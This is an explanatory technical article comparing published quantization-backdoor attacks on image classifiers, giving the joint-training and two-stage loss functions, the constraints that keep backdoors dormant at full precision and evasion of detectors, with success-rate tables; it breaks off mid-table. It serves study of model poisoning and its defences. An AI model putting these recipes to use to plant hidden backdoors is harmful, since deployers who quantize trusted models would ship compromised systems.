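At 4 bits, random rounding errors typically shift the neuron's value as far as perfectly aligned errors can at 8 bits. This fits the fact that untampered networks lose accuracy at 4 bits. It may also explain why a generally fragile AlexNet collapsed at 4 bits but remained accurate at 8.

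Hong and colleagues saw the effect of this extra room in several experiments. Their backdoor in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 29.3% at full precision, 30.8% at 8 bits and 96.2% at 4 bits. When they tried to make MobileNetV2 misclassify one chosen image, the attack worked in one of ten trials at 8 bits and in all ten at 4 bits. When they reduced the backdoor's importance during training to a tenth of its usual level, ResNet18's attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 85.9% at 8 bits but stayed at 100% at 4 bits.

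A successful attack at 8 bits is more notable than one at 4 bits because the attacker has to produce a large change in behaviour from rounding errors about one-eighteenth the size, in a format that deployers have good reason to consider harmless. Hong and colleagues succeeded in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset they tried, with success rates of at least 94%.

The one failure was VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset with a larger trigger and a different training method, and their attack success rate at 8 bits was 99.35%, so 8-bit rounding can leave enough room for a backdoor in that network.

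## How does joint training hide a backdoor from the full-precision model?

In joint training, the attacker optimises the full-precision model and a simulated quantized copy of it together, using one loss function that combines both networks' errors. For triggered images, the loss uses the true class as the full-precision model's label and the target class as the quantized copy's label. Tian et al. and Hong et al. developed nearly the same loss in 2021, but they simulated quantization and tested their models differently.

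### One loss for two networks

A loss function reduces a network's errors on the training images to a single number, and training adjusts the weights to lower that number. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for one image equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the class the trainer labelled as correct. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives about 6.9.

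The loss that Tian and colleagues use has one part for each network. As before, f is the full-precision model, f̂ the quantized one, x a clean image of class y, x_tr the same image with the trigger, and t the target class. Writing l for cross-entropy, the loss for each training image is:

loss = loss_full + α · loss_quant

loss_full = (1 − β) · l(f(x), y) + β · l(f(x_tr), y)

loss_quant = (1 − γ) · l(f̂(x), y) + γ · l(f̂(x_tr), t)

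The constant α sets how much the quantized copy's errors count compared with the full-precision model's. For each model, β and γ divide the weight between clean and triggered images. In the quantization experiments, α was 1 and β and γ were both 0.5, so all four terms counted equally. Each term corresponds to one of the attacker's four conditions.

The table shows the four terms for a picture of a ship, with "aeroplane" as the target class. The losses in the last column are invented but typical of a clean network that was never trained on the trigger.

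| Term | Network | Image | Class labelled as correct | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(f(x), y) | Full-precision | Clean | Ship | 0.01 |
| l(f(x_tr), y) | Full-precision | Triggered | Ship | 0.01 |
| l(f̂(x), y) | Quantized copy | Clean | Ship | 0.01 |
| l(f̂(x_tr), t) | Quantized copy | Triggered | Aeroplane | 6.91 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the last term, so the first weight updates make the quantized copy more likely to classify images with the white square as "aeroplane". The full-precision model has the same weights before rounding, so it begins to classify them that way too, and the second term rises.

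If rounding changed nothing, the two networks would give the same probabilities for the triggered ship, and the second and fourth terms would be −ln p(ship) and −ln p(aeroplane). The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the terms can't sum to less than 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A network reaches that minimum by giving each class a probability of 0.5, which is no use to the attacker. The sum can go lower only if the two networks give different probabilities, and rounding is the only difference between them. Lowering the loss therefore produces the aligned rounding errors described earlier, without the attacker having to choose them weight by weight.

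In the later version of their paper, Tian and colleagues tested whether the full-precision part of the loss was necessary by training ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with only the quantized part. MNTD, one of the backdoor detectors they used, then ranked a compromised full-precision model as more suspicious than a clean one at least 86% of the time. Without the full-precision part, the attacker has no way to keep the released model looking normal.

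Hong and colleagues start from a clean network that has already finished training and retrain it with their own loss. In the same notation, it is:

loss = l(f(x), y) + λ · Σᵢ [α · l(f(x_tr), y) + β · l(f̂ᵢ(x_tr), t)]

The sum runs over a set of bit widths, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5, and f̂ᵢ is the copy quantized to i bits. In the full-precision model, the first term preserves ordinary accuracy and the α term keeps the backdoor dormant. The β term activates the backdoor in each quantized copy. The constant λ sets the overall weight of the attack. The two papers use α and β for different things.

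Hong and colleagues' more general formula, which also covers attacks without a trigger, subtracts the quantized copy's loss instead of adding it. Training then increases the quantized model's errors, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to cause errors. A backdoor must produce one particular wrong answer, so its version of the formula adds the quantized copy's loss and treats the target class as the correct label.

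The backdoor loss has no term for the quantized model's accuracy on clean images, so it covers only three of the four conditions. For the fourth, the attacker relies on the quantized weights being close enough to those of the accurate full-precision model to keep the quantized model accurate. This mostly worked, as the results below show.

### Getting a gradient through rounding

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, or slope, of the loss. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs the straight-through estimator to train the quantized copy.

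Let w be a stored weight and ŵ the value it has after the software rounds it and converts it back. With a zero point of 0, ŵ = s · round(w/s). The loss depends on ŵ, which depends on w, so the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂ŵ × ∂ŵ/∂w

The first factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded weight ŵ, and the software can calculate it in the usual way. The second factor is the slope of the rounding step. At a scale of 0.01, weights of 0.0537 and 0.0538 both round to 0.05. Because ŵ doesn't change, the second factor is zero, and so is the product. The only exceptions are the boundaries between rounded values, such as 0.055, where ŵ jumps and has no slope. With an exact calculation, the two terms for the quantized copy would never change any weights.

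The straight-through estimator replaces the second factor with 1. The software still rounds the weights when it calculates the network's output, but it calculates gradients as if rounding left the weights unchanged.

Suppose the loss would fall if ŵ were larger than 0.05. The estimator passes that slope on to w, and each training step raises w by, say, 0.0004. After three steps w is 0.0549, which still rounds to 0.05, but the fourth takes it to 0.0553, which rounds to 0.06. The small changes add up because the software keeps w in full precision and rounds only the copy.

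In this example, the full-precision weight has risen by 0.0016 and the rounded weight by 0.01, about six times as much. Each weight also receives a gradient from the full-precision terms, which the software calculates at w instead of ŵ. Across millions of weights, these two gradients can produce a network that behaves differently before and after rounding.

The estimator is only an approximation because it assumes that ŵ moves whenever w does, when in fact ŵ stays still for several steps and then jumps too far. Tian and colleagues write that this makes the optimisation less effective and is one reason some of their training runs failed.

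### What each group simulated

During training, Tian and colleagues round only the weights, whereas a real int8 conversion also rounds the activations. At the start of each training step, they make a new copy of the network in which each layer applies its rounded weights to the unrounded output of the previous layer.

Joint training simulates quantization of the weights but not the activations, for two reasons. First, the deployer sets the activation ranges by calibrating on images the attacker doesn't know, so a backdoor that depended on how activations round might fail with different images. Leaving activations out of the simulation reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Second, to imitate the deployer fully, the attacker would have to collect activations and search for the best ranges again at every training step, which might take too long to be practical.

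For two of the three architectures, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, the simulation also leaves out the earlier layers. Tian and colleagues found that the attack worked better when they rounded only the later layers during training, even though the deployer quantizes every layer. The table shows the average attack success rate, with its standard deviation, after a real conversion of all the layers.

| Dataset | Network | All layers rounded in training | Only later layers rounded in training |
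|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 42.3 ± 46.6% | 99.1 ± 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 79.0 ± 39.1% | 98.4 ± 2.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 48.8 ± 44.5% | 96.6 ± 6.5% |

The paper reports this pattern but doesn't explain it. A backdoor spread over every layer may be easier to disturb when the converter also rounds the activations, which the training didn't account for. The straight-through estimator's errors may also build up over more layers. The attack worked well on VGG-16 with every layer rounded, so the problem isn't universal.

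Hong and colleagues quantize both weights and activations, with one scale for each layer, using their own PyTorch code. According to the later version of Tian and colleagues' paper, that code skips the search for the best activation ranges on a calibration set, which makes the attack easier. Tian and colleagues converted their models with PyTorch's own tool for ARM processors, so their success rates are closer to what a deployer would see.

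Hong and colleagues contribute an attack that covers several bit widths with one model. This is hard because the same weight can round up at one width and down at the next. The table shows this for a weight of 0.0537 in a layer whose largest weight is 1.27, using the symmetric scale formula given earlier.

| Bits | Scale | Integer | Value after rounding | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0100 | 5 | 0.0500 | −0.0037 |
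| 7 | 0.0202 | 3 | 0.0605 | +0.0068 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 1 | 0.0410 | −0.0127 |
| 5 | 0.0847 | 1 | 0.0847 | +0.0310 |
| 4 | 0.1814 | 0 | 0 | −0.0537 |

This weight's quantization error changes sign each time the deployer removes a bit, so an error that helps activate the backdoor at 8 bits may work against it at 7. The attacker needs the errors of millions of weights to add up to the same wrong answer at every bit width in the sum.

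### How well the 8-bit attack worked

Tian and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a white square as the trigger and a different target class for each run. Their best-known figures, from the April 2021 preprint, are CIFAR-10 success rates of 99.7 ± 0.2% for VGG-16 and 80.0 ± 37.2% for ResNet-18 over five runs. The later journal version used ten runs and reports 89.7 ± 29.9% and 88.4 ± 27.8%, respectively. Papers that cite this attack can therefore quote quite different averages, depending on the version used.

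Both sets of figures are for a distilled variant of the attack, which trains the full-precision model to imitate a clean network's output scores so that detectors are less likely to flag it. The results for the plain joint loss are in the appendix, where both versions give the same numbers. The table shows all of these results as average attack success rates after conversion to int8, with standard deviations across runs.

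| Dataset | Network | Plain loss, 5 runs | Distilled, 5 runs (preprint) | Distilled, 10 runs (journal) | Median of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 89.7 ± 29.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.1 ± 1.3% | 80.0 ± 37.2% | 88.4 ± 27.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 98.4 ± 2.6% | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 99.7% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 99.8 ± 0.1% | 88.1 ± 19.8% | 87.3 ± 17.7% | 97.9% |
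| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB | MobileNet | 96.6 ± 6.5% | 73.9 ± 31.9% | 82.7 ± 26.9% | 99.7% |

An average of 80.0 ± 37.2% fits four runs at about 97% to 99% and a fifth at roughly 5% to 13%, in which the backdoor barely activated, rather than a backdoor that usually worked four times out of five. The ten-run average and spread for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 similarly fit nine runs close to 100% and one close to zero. For MobileNet on GTSRB, at least two of the ten runs must have fallen short, because a single failure can't pull the average down to 82.7% when the median is 99.7%.

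The VGG-16 results also show that five runs can easily miss occasional failures. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance of seeing no failures in five. The preprint's spread of 0.2 points made the attack on that network look more dependable than it was.

These failures matter less to an attacker than the averages suggest, because the attacker can quantize each model before releasing it, discard the ones where the backdoor doesn't work, and train again. Tian and colleagues also note that an attacker may need several attempts and can pick the best. The median, which was at least 97.9% in every setting, is therefore a better guide to the risk than the mean. The failures do show that the training is unstable, which is why Ma and colleagues divided it into two stages.

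Almost all of the instability appears in the distilled variant. With the plain loss, the lowest average was 96.6% and the largest standard deviation was 6.5 points. Tian and colleagues suggest that 8-bit rounding leaves the attacker little room, so the approximate optimisation method sometimes fails when given an extra goal.

The plain loss was more reliable but reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision VGG-16 scored 90.4%, compared with 92.9% for a clean network, and ResNet-18 scored 92.4% instead of 93.8%. With distillation, the accuracy of the preprint's models fell by at most 0.7 points. A customer who knows VGG-16's usual CIFAR-10 score might question a 2.5-point drop, but nobody would have a reason to on a private dataset with no published scores.

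Quantization itself lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points with the plain loss and at most 0.5 points with distillation.

The backdoor was also dormant at full precision. Tian and colleagues measured this by the model's accuracy on triggered images, not by the attack success rate. With the plain loss, adding the trigger lowered full-precision accuracy by at most 0.3 points in all six settings. With distillation, the largest drop was 1.3 points. Even a tester who knew the exact trigger would find almost nothing wrong with either kind of model at full precision.

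### Results at 32, 8 and 4 bits

Hong and colleagues tested four networks on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The target was always the first class, and the trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner, 4 by 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 by 8 for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rate of each compromised model.

| Dataset | Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
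| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 9.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

These rates count every triggered test image, including the tenth of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images that already belong to the target class. A rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the trigger has no effect, and random guessing gives the same rate. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding rate is 0.5%.

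By that standard, six of the eight backdoors were dormant at full precision. The exceptions were VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. With the trigger added, the full-precision VGG16 classified 29.3% of the test set, or 2,930 images, as the target class. At most 1,000 of those images belong to that class, so the trigger already worked on at least 1,930 of the 9,000 images from the other nine classes, or 21%. The same calculation gives a similar share for ResNet18, so a tester who had the trigger would notice both backdoors.

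Quantization still raised the attack's success rate a great deal on ResNet18, but by only 1.5 points on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 at 8 bits. Such a small rise would be expected if training failed to make the full-precision and quantized networks respond differently to the trigger. When they respond alike, the loss is lowest at a compromise between the true class and the target class, so some triggered images are assigned to each. At 4 bits, where rounding errors are much larger, the two networks did respond differently.

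The failure probably has more to do with this particular training run or network than with VGG16 in general. Tian and colleagues reached 99.8% on the same architecture and dataset with a similar loss. Their clean VGG16 was 92.9% accurate, while Hong and colleagues' was only 84.5% accurate, so the networks weren't equivalent. Hong and colleagues also report only one success rate for each setting, with no measure of spread. Tian and colleagues' distilled runs varied so much that a single failure or success is weak evidence of how often the attack works.

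Hong and colleagues' table shows that quantization slightly lowered the compromised models' accuracy on ordinary images, although they write that the backdoor causes no loss of accuracy. At 8 bits, the compromised ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 91.4%, while a clean one stayed at 93.6%. The compromised VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet fell from 42.1% to 39.9%, while a clean one lost 0.1 points. The drops in the compromised models may occur because the loss function has no term that directly protects the quantized model's accuracy on clean images. Tian and colleagues' loss function includes that term, and their models lost no more than 0.5 points.

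At 4 bits the comparison goes the other way. All eight compromised models were more accurate than their clean counterparts:

| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Compromised, CIFAR-10 | Clean, Tiny ImageNet | Compromised, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.9% | 76.7% | 20.6% | 34.0% |
| VGG16 | 71.0% | 81.6% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| ResNet18 | 84.7% | 88.6% | 44.5% | 49.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 66.8% | 79.8% | 2.0% | 14.8% |

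The backdoored network is more accurate at 4 bits than the clean networks, probably because the attacker's training resembles quantization-aware training, which makes networks more tolerant of rounding. The clean networks were not trained this way. A deployer who compared several downloaded models at 4 bits and kept the most accurate would tend to choose the backdoored one.

The attack doesn't depend on a careful choice of weights for the terms in the loss. Hong and colleagues also tried β values between the 1 and 0.1 described earlier, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with α kept at 1. The backdoor's success rate at 8 bits was 96.9% with β at 0.5 and 89.1% at 0.25. The full-precision rate stayed near 10% for the three higher values of β but rose to 28.3% at 0.1. A smaller β puts relatively more weight on keeping the backdoor dormant, so one would expect this rate to fall. With only one model for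 each value, the rise may just be variation between runs.

### The same method without a trigger, and with pruning

Hong and colleagues adapted the loss to three attacks that need no trigger. The first destroys accuracy by training the quantized copy towards a fixed, high loss on ordinary images. At 8 bits, this reduced VGG16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 41.8% to 0.6%, about the same as random guessing. A deployer who tested the quantized model's accuracy would reject it. The second attack applies the same loss term to a single class. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 recognised 98.9% of that class at full precision and none of it at 8 bits, while it classified 92.4% of the other images correctly. A careful deployer would also notice the drop of about nine points in overall accuracy. The third attack makes the quantized model give a chosen wrong answer for one chosen image, with almost no effect on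 overall accuracy. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it worked in all ten trials at 8 bits and in none at full precision, and average accuracy was 85.6% in both cases.

Tian and colleagues also used their loss against pruning, replacing the quantized copy with one that lacks the filters with the smallest weights. An automatic tool sets the pruning rate for each layer, so the attacker first runs it on a clean network to predict those rates. At an overall pruning rate of 30%, the distilled attack's average success rate ranged from 89.5% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to 99.4% for ResNet-18 on GTSRB. If the attacker knew only that the overall rate would be between 30% and 50%, training on three pruned copies at once kept success above 89%, except for one result of 65%. In the later version of the paper, Tian and colleagues argue that quantization is generally harder to attack, because pruning changes the network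 more and gives the attacker more room. Their distilled results support this, with a standard deviation of at most 8.9 points for pruning and up to 37.2 for quantization. The plain loss gave the opposite result, with a lowest average success rate of 96.6% for quantization and 73.1% for pruning. The pruning figure, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, rose to 98.2% only after the attacker corrected the predicted layer rates and trained again.

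## How did the two-stage attack on TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile work?

The attacker first trains a classifier with an ordinary backdoor, then retrains it to ignore the trigger without changing the integers that the converter will calculate from its weights. The released full-precision model treats triggered images normally, but quantization brings back the backdoored network from the first stage. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Models* (2021), the preprint of Ma, Qiu and colleagues' paper on commercial frameworks, describes the method and reports success rates close to 100% after conversion. It also claims that the attack is much more stable than joint training. A later replication supports the high success rates but not the advantage over joint training.

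### The trouble with joint training

Ma and colleagues first trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a joint loss containing the same four terms that Tian and colleagues used. Partway through training, the quantized model's clean accuracy dropped and then fluctuated. Its attack success rate began to rise at about the same time, but it also fluctuated and was rarely high. The two measures were seldom high together, so the researchers couldn't find a good point to stop training.

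Ma and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to a conflict between its goals, since both networks share the same stored weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain joint loss of Tian and colleagues contains the same conflict and averaged at least 96.6% in all six of their settings. The starting point may matter. According to Li and colleagues, who later reran the attacks, both joint-training groups start from a clean network that has finished training, so most of the loss is already low. Ma and colleagues describe training a clean full-precision model and a backdoored quantized one concurrently, which may mean that they started from scratch. They also show curves for only one network and one dataset, so their experiment is weak evidence that joint training usually fails, though it is good evidence that it can.

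### Planting the backdoor, then hiding it

In the first stage, the attacker trains a full-precision network with the ordinary BadNets method, poisoning 1% of the training images. Quantizing this network gives an int8 network with the same backdoor. The attacker records the int8 network's integers and scales but doesn't release either network.

In the second stage, the attacker continues training the full-precision network on clean images and on "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. In the notation used for joint training, this part of the loss is:

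L_remove = Σ l(f(x), y) + Σ l(f(x_tr), y)

The clean images preserve accuracy, and the cover images teach the network that the white square means nothing. With only these terms, the backdoor would probably disappear from the quantized version too, since nothing would hold its weights in place. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for changing them:

L_keep = (1/n) Σ (q − q₀)² + Σ (s − s₀)²

Here q is the integer that a weight currently rounds to, and q₀ is the integer it rounded to after the first stage. A layer's current scale is s, and its original scale is s₀. The factor 1/n appears to average the first sum over the weights. The penalty is zero when every integer and scale is unchanged.

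The full second-stage loss, with its two constraints, is:

L = L_remove + λ · L_keep

subject to |w/s₀ − w₀/s₀| ≤ 0.5 for every weight, and s = s₀ for every layer.

In this formula, w is a full-precision weight and w₀ is its value after the first stage. Dividing a weight by the scale expresses it in integer steps, so the first constraint lets the weight move by at most half a step. Ma and colleagues set λ to 1, so the two parts count equally. They used squared differences in the penalty but found that absolute differences worked equally well.

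Unlike the joint loss, this loss doesn't train any network to classify triggered images as the target class, because the quantized network already does so and only has to stay unchanged. The remaining task is to find full-precision weights that round to the same integers but don't respond to the trigger.

Ma and colleagues say they needed their fast emulator because calculating the loss meant running the quantized model on all the training images, but none of the published second-stage terms above requires this. The joint loss they tried first does, and they would also have needed the emulator to track the attack success rate during training.

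To enforce the constraints, Ma and colleagues use projected gradient descent. After each ordinary training update, the software moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the nearest point inside. Researchers more often use this technique to make adversarial examples, where it limits how far each pixel of an image can change. Ma and colleagues note that the limit has to apply to each weight separately, because a limit on the total movement would let one weight travel several steps if the others stayed still.

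### Why the scale has to stay the same

A quantized weight's value is its integer multiplied by the scale, so changing the scale changes every weight that uses it. The table shows how a 1% increase in the scale changes three example weights.

| Full-precision weight | Integer at scale 0.0100 | Value after rounding | Integer at scale 0.0101 | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 5 | 0.0500 | 5 | 0.0505 |
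| 0.400 | 40 | 0.4000 | 40 | 0.4040 |
| 1.200 | 120 | 1.2000 | 119 | 1.2019 |

The middle weight keeps its integer, but its value changes by 0.004, which is close to the largest possible rounding error at the original scale. The largest weight gets a new integer because 1% of 120 steps is more than one step. A backdoor that depends on tiny differences across a layer may not survive such changes.

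The deployer's converter recalculates each layer's scale from the weights, so the attacker can't preserve the old scale by writing it into the released file. The attacker has to keep the weight that sets the scale unchanged and make sure no other weight in the layer exceeds it in magnitude. This restricts the attacker only slightly, since a layer may have thousands of other weights to adjust.

### Does the half-step limit keep the integers fixed?

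Keeping a scaled weight within 0.5 of its starting value guarantees that it rounds to the same integer only if it starts exactly on an integer. A scaled weight of 10.0 can move anywhere between 9.5 and 10.5 and still round to 10. A scaled weight of 10.4 also rounds to 10, but its permitted range runs from 9.9 to 10.9, and anything above 10.5 rounds to 11.

| Scaled weight after the first stage | Permitted range | Integer to keep | Share of the range that rounds to a different integer |
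|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 10 | 0% |
| 10.25 | 9.75 to 10.75 | 10 | 25% |
| 10.4 | 9.9 to 10.9 | 10 | 40% |
| 9.6 | 9.1 to 10.1 | 10 | 40% |

Ma and colleagues say that the limit preserves the integers in the "ideal situation", where the scaled weights are already close to whole numbers. The first-stage loss has no term that would move them closer to whole numbers, and in an ordinary network they can lie anywhere between two integers. If they were spread evenly and each moved to a random point in its permitted range, a quarter of them would end up with a different integer. Li and colleagues disabled the backdoor by flipping the weights with the largest rounding errors. These weights lie closest to a rounding boundary, so they are the most likely to cross it.

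Suppose the neuron from the earlier example, with 108 trigger inputs and a scale of 0.01, has a total of 0.24 on a triggered image after the first stage, so it is on. To hide the backdoor, the attacker needs the total to be below zero at full precision but still 0.24 after rounding. The table shows what happens when training lowers every weight as far as the rules allow.

| Starting position of the weights | Rules in force | Total at full precision | Total after rounding |
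|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on integers | Half-step limit | −0.30 | 0.24 |
| Spread evenly between integers | Half-step limit | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Spread evenly between integers | Half-step limit, and no integer may change | −0.17 | 0.24 |

In the second row, half of the weights cross a boundary and each lose a whole step. These 54 steps of 0.01 lower the rounded total by 0.54, the same amount as the full-precision total fell, so training within the half-step limit has removed the backdoor from both versions. In the third row, weights that start close to a boundary can move only a short distance. The full-precision total falls less but still drops below zero, and the rounded total doesn't change.

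The penalty L_keep is meant to produce something like the third row. It is zero while a weight keeps its original integer, and it pushes the weight back if the integer changes. Training needs something like the straight-through estimator to get a useful gradient from this penalty. The penalty only discourages changes, so a weight may still cross a boundary if that reduces the rest of the loss enough.

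The paper describes the limit in two inconsistent ways. One sentence centres the permitted range on the quantized weight, so 10.4 could move only between 9.5 and 10.5 and would still round to 10. The equations instead centre the range on the weight's value before rounding.

The penalty wasn't enough by itself either. Ma and colleagues kept it in the loss and varied the two constraints in an experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The quantized model's attack success rate stayed near 100% only when the scales were completely fixed and the half-step limit applied to the weights. Otherwise, it fell as the full-precision model unlearned the trigger. The published comparison doesn't include a test with both constraints but no penalty, so it doesn't show how many weights would have crossed a boundary without the penalty.

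Ma and colleagues add that the limit can be smaller than half a step but not larger. With a limit of a tenth of a step, only weights that start within a tenth of a step of a rounding boundary could change their integer. That is about one in five weights if they are spread evenly. A smaller limit also makes the backdoor harder to hide at full precision.

### Results on TensorFlow Lite

Ma and colleagues attacked three networks on three datasets and converted each model with TensorFlow Lite's full-integer quantization. In the table, "before hiding" and "released" mean the full-precision model after the first and second stages, respectively.

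| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, released → int8 | Attack success before hiding | Attack success, released | Attack success, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG16 | 99.27% → 99.55% | 100.00% | 1.04% | 99.26% |
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 99.41% → 99.65% | 100.00% | 0.24% | 100.00% |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 99.50% → 99.68% | 100.00% | 0.22% | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.39% → 92.08% | 99.78% | 0.81% | 99.35% |
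| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 93.93% → 93.47% | 99.81% | 0.63% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.23% → 93.80% | 99.88% | 0.50% | 99.78% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 98.65% → 98.85% | 99.78% | 0.41% | 98.79% |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 98.67% → 98.68% | 99.88% | 0.25% | 99.84% |
| GTSRB | ResNet50 | 98.65% → 99.11% | 99.81% | 0.27% | 99.52% |

The second stage reduced the backdoor's success rate at full precision from at least 99.78% to between 0.22% and 1.04%. After conversion to int8, the rate was between 98.79% and 100%, and no model fell more than one percentage point below its first-stage network. VGG16's rate dropped the most on every dataset, but the paper doesn't discuss why.

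Ma and colleagues attribute the released models' small success rates to ordinary mistakes, since an imperfect classifier will sometimes choose the target class anyway. This fits most of the results but not VGG16 on MNIST. That model misclassified only 73 of the 10,000 clean test images, but its 1.04% success rate means it put about 94 of roughly 9,000 triggered images in the target class. The trigger must have caused at least a few of those errors, although a tester would be unlikely to recognise a backdoor from such a small effect.

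The attack also had little effect on accuracy. The compromised int8 models ranged from 0.15 points worse to 0.23 points better than the clean int8 models described earlier. At full precision, the largest loss was half a point, for ResNet50 on GTSRB.

On MNIST and GTSRB, the compromised models became slightly more accurate when quantized. One likely reason is that the int8 model is nearly the same as the first-stage network, which was never trained to remove the backdoor. On GTSRB, the quantized ResNet50 classified about 58 more of the 12,630 test images correctly. A deployer would probably welcome such a gain rather than treat it as a warning.

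The second stage should also work with other kinds of backdoor, since it preserves whatever the first stage put into the integers. Ma and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 with a backdoor that responded to the white square only on images from one class. The attack's success rate was 97.50% before the backdoor was hidden, 0.60% in the released model and 97.50% after conversion to int8.

### Results on PyTorch Mobile

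The PyTorch Mobile experiment was much smaller. Ma and colleagues used one network, VGG16, with CIFAR-10 and the same trigger, and converted it for both types of processor.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.58% | 0.7% |
| Int8 with FBGEMM, for x86 processors | 92.59% | 99.51% |
| Int8 with QNNPACK, for ARM processors | 92.63% | 99.52% |

The backdoor was as effective on PyTorch Mobile as on TensorFlow Lite, and clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.05 points. According to the paper, FBGEMM and QNNPACK quantize the weights differently. The paper gives only one full-precision result, which suggests that the same released model worked with both backends, but it doesn't say so directly or explain how the second stage handled two sets of integers.

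These results show that the method doesn't depend on a quirk of TensorFlow Lite. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds on PyTorch Mobile, because the paper reports results for only one network and one dataset and doesn't report how they vary across runs.

### Was the two-stage attack more reliable?

Ma and colleagues compare their worst result with the worst from each of the other three groups:

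| Attack | Worst case cited | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | MobileNet on GTSRB | 82.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 30.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | VGG13 on DermaMNIST | 82.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | VGG16 on GTSRB | 98.8% |

The comparison takes the figures for the other three attacks from the original papers, where the networks, datasets, triggers and conversion methods differed. The group tried a joint loss itself but did not rerun anyone else's code.

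The 82.7% figure comes from the distilled variant of the joint attack. The two-stage attack doesn't train the model to imitate a clean network's scores, so the plain joint loss is the fairer comparison. Both groups tested VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Across these four combinations, Tian and colleagues' joint attack with the plain loss averaged between 99.1% and 100%, and the two-stage attack reached between 98.79% and 99.84%. The joint attack did slightly better on three of the four.

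Ma and colleagues also object that Tian and colleagues attacked only part of the network and got much worse results when they attacked every layer. That is true of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the choice affects only the attacker's training, so an attacker loses nothing by attacking only part of the network.

The two-stage attack seems to preserve accuracy better than the plain joint loss. The plain joint loss lowered the full-precision accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points, whereas a VGG-16 backdoored in two stages was 0.6 points more accurate than its clean counterpart. Ma and colleagues also attacked ResNet50, a deeper network than any that Tian and colleagues tested. But their trigger covered 36 pixels, while Li and colleagues describe the trigger in the earlier attack as covering nine. A larger trigger changes more input pixels, which may make the attack easier.

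The comparisons with the other two attacks are also weak. The 30.8% was the only 8-bit failure Hong and colleagues reported. For Pan and colleagues' attack, the paper infers from the similar loss function that results would vary widely between runs, but doesn't test this.

The paper reports that ten repetitions of the two-stage attack showed "negligible variance". It doesn't give the ten results, their average or their standard deviation, and it doesn't identify the network and dataset used.

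An appendix about backdoor detectors provides much better evidence of stability than the statement about ten repetitions. Ma and colleagues trained 20 compromised VGG16 models on each of the three datasets, 60 in all, with 1.5% of the training images poisoned instead of 1%. They report that the attack's success rate was always below 1% before quantization and above 99% afterwards. If one run in twenty normally failed, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be less than 5%. However, the researchers tested only one architecture and don't say in the appendix whether they discarded any failed models.

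### An independent rerun

To test their defence, Li and colleagues ran three of the attacks on ResNet18 using the code each group released. They left out the attack by Pan and colleagues because its code wasn't public. They ran each experiment at least three times and excluded images that already belonged to the target class, so the success rates are comparable. The table gives the averages after quantization with no defence.

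| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8 bits | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | Tiny ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 99.87% | 99.49% | 99.75% | 98.34% |
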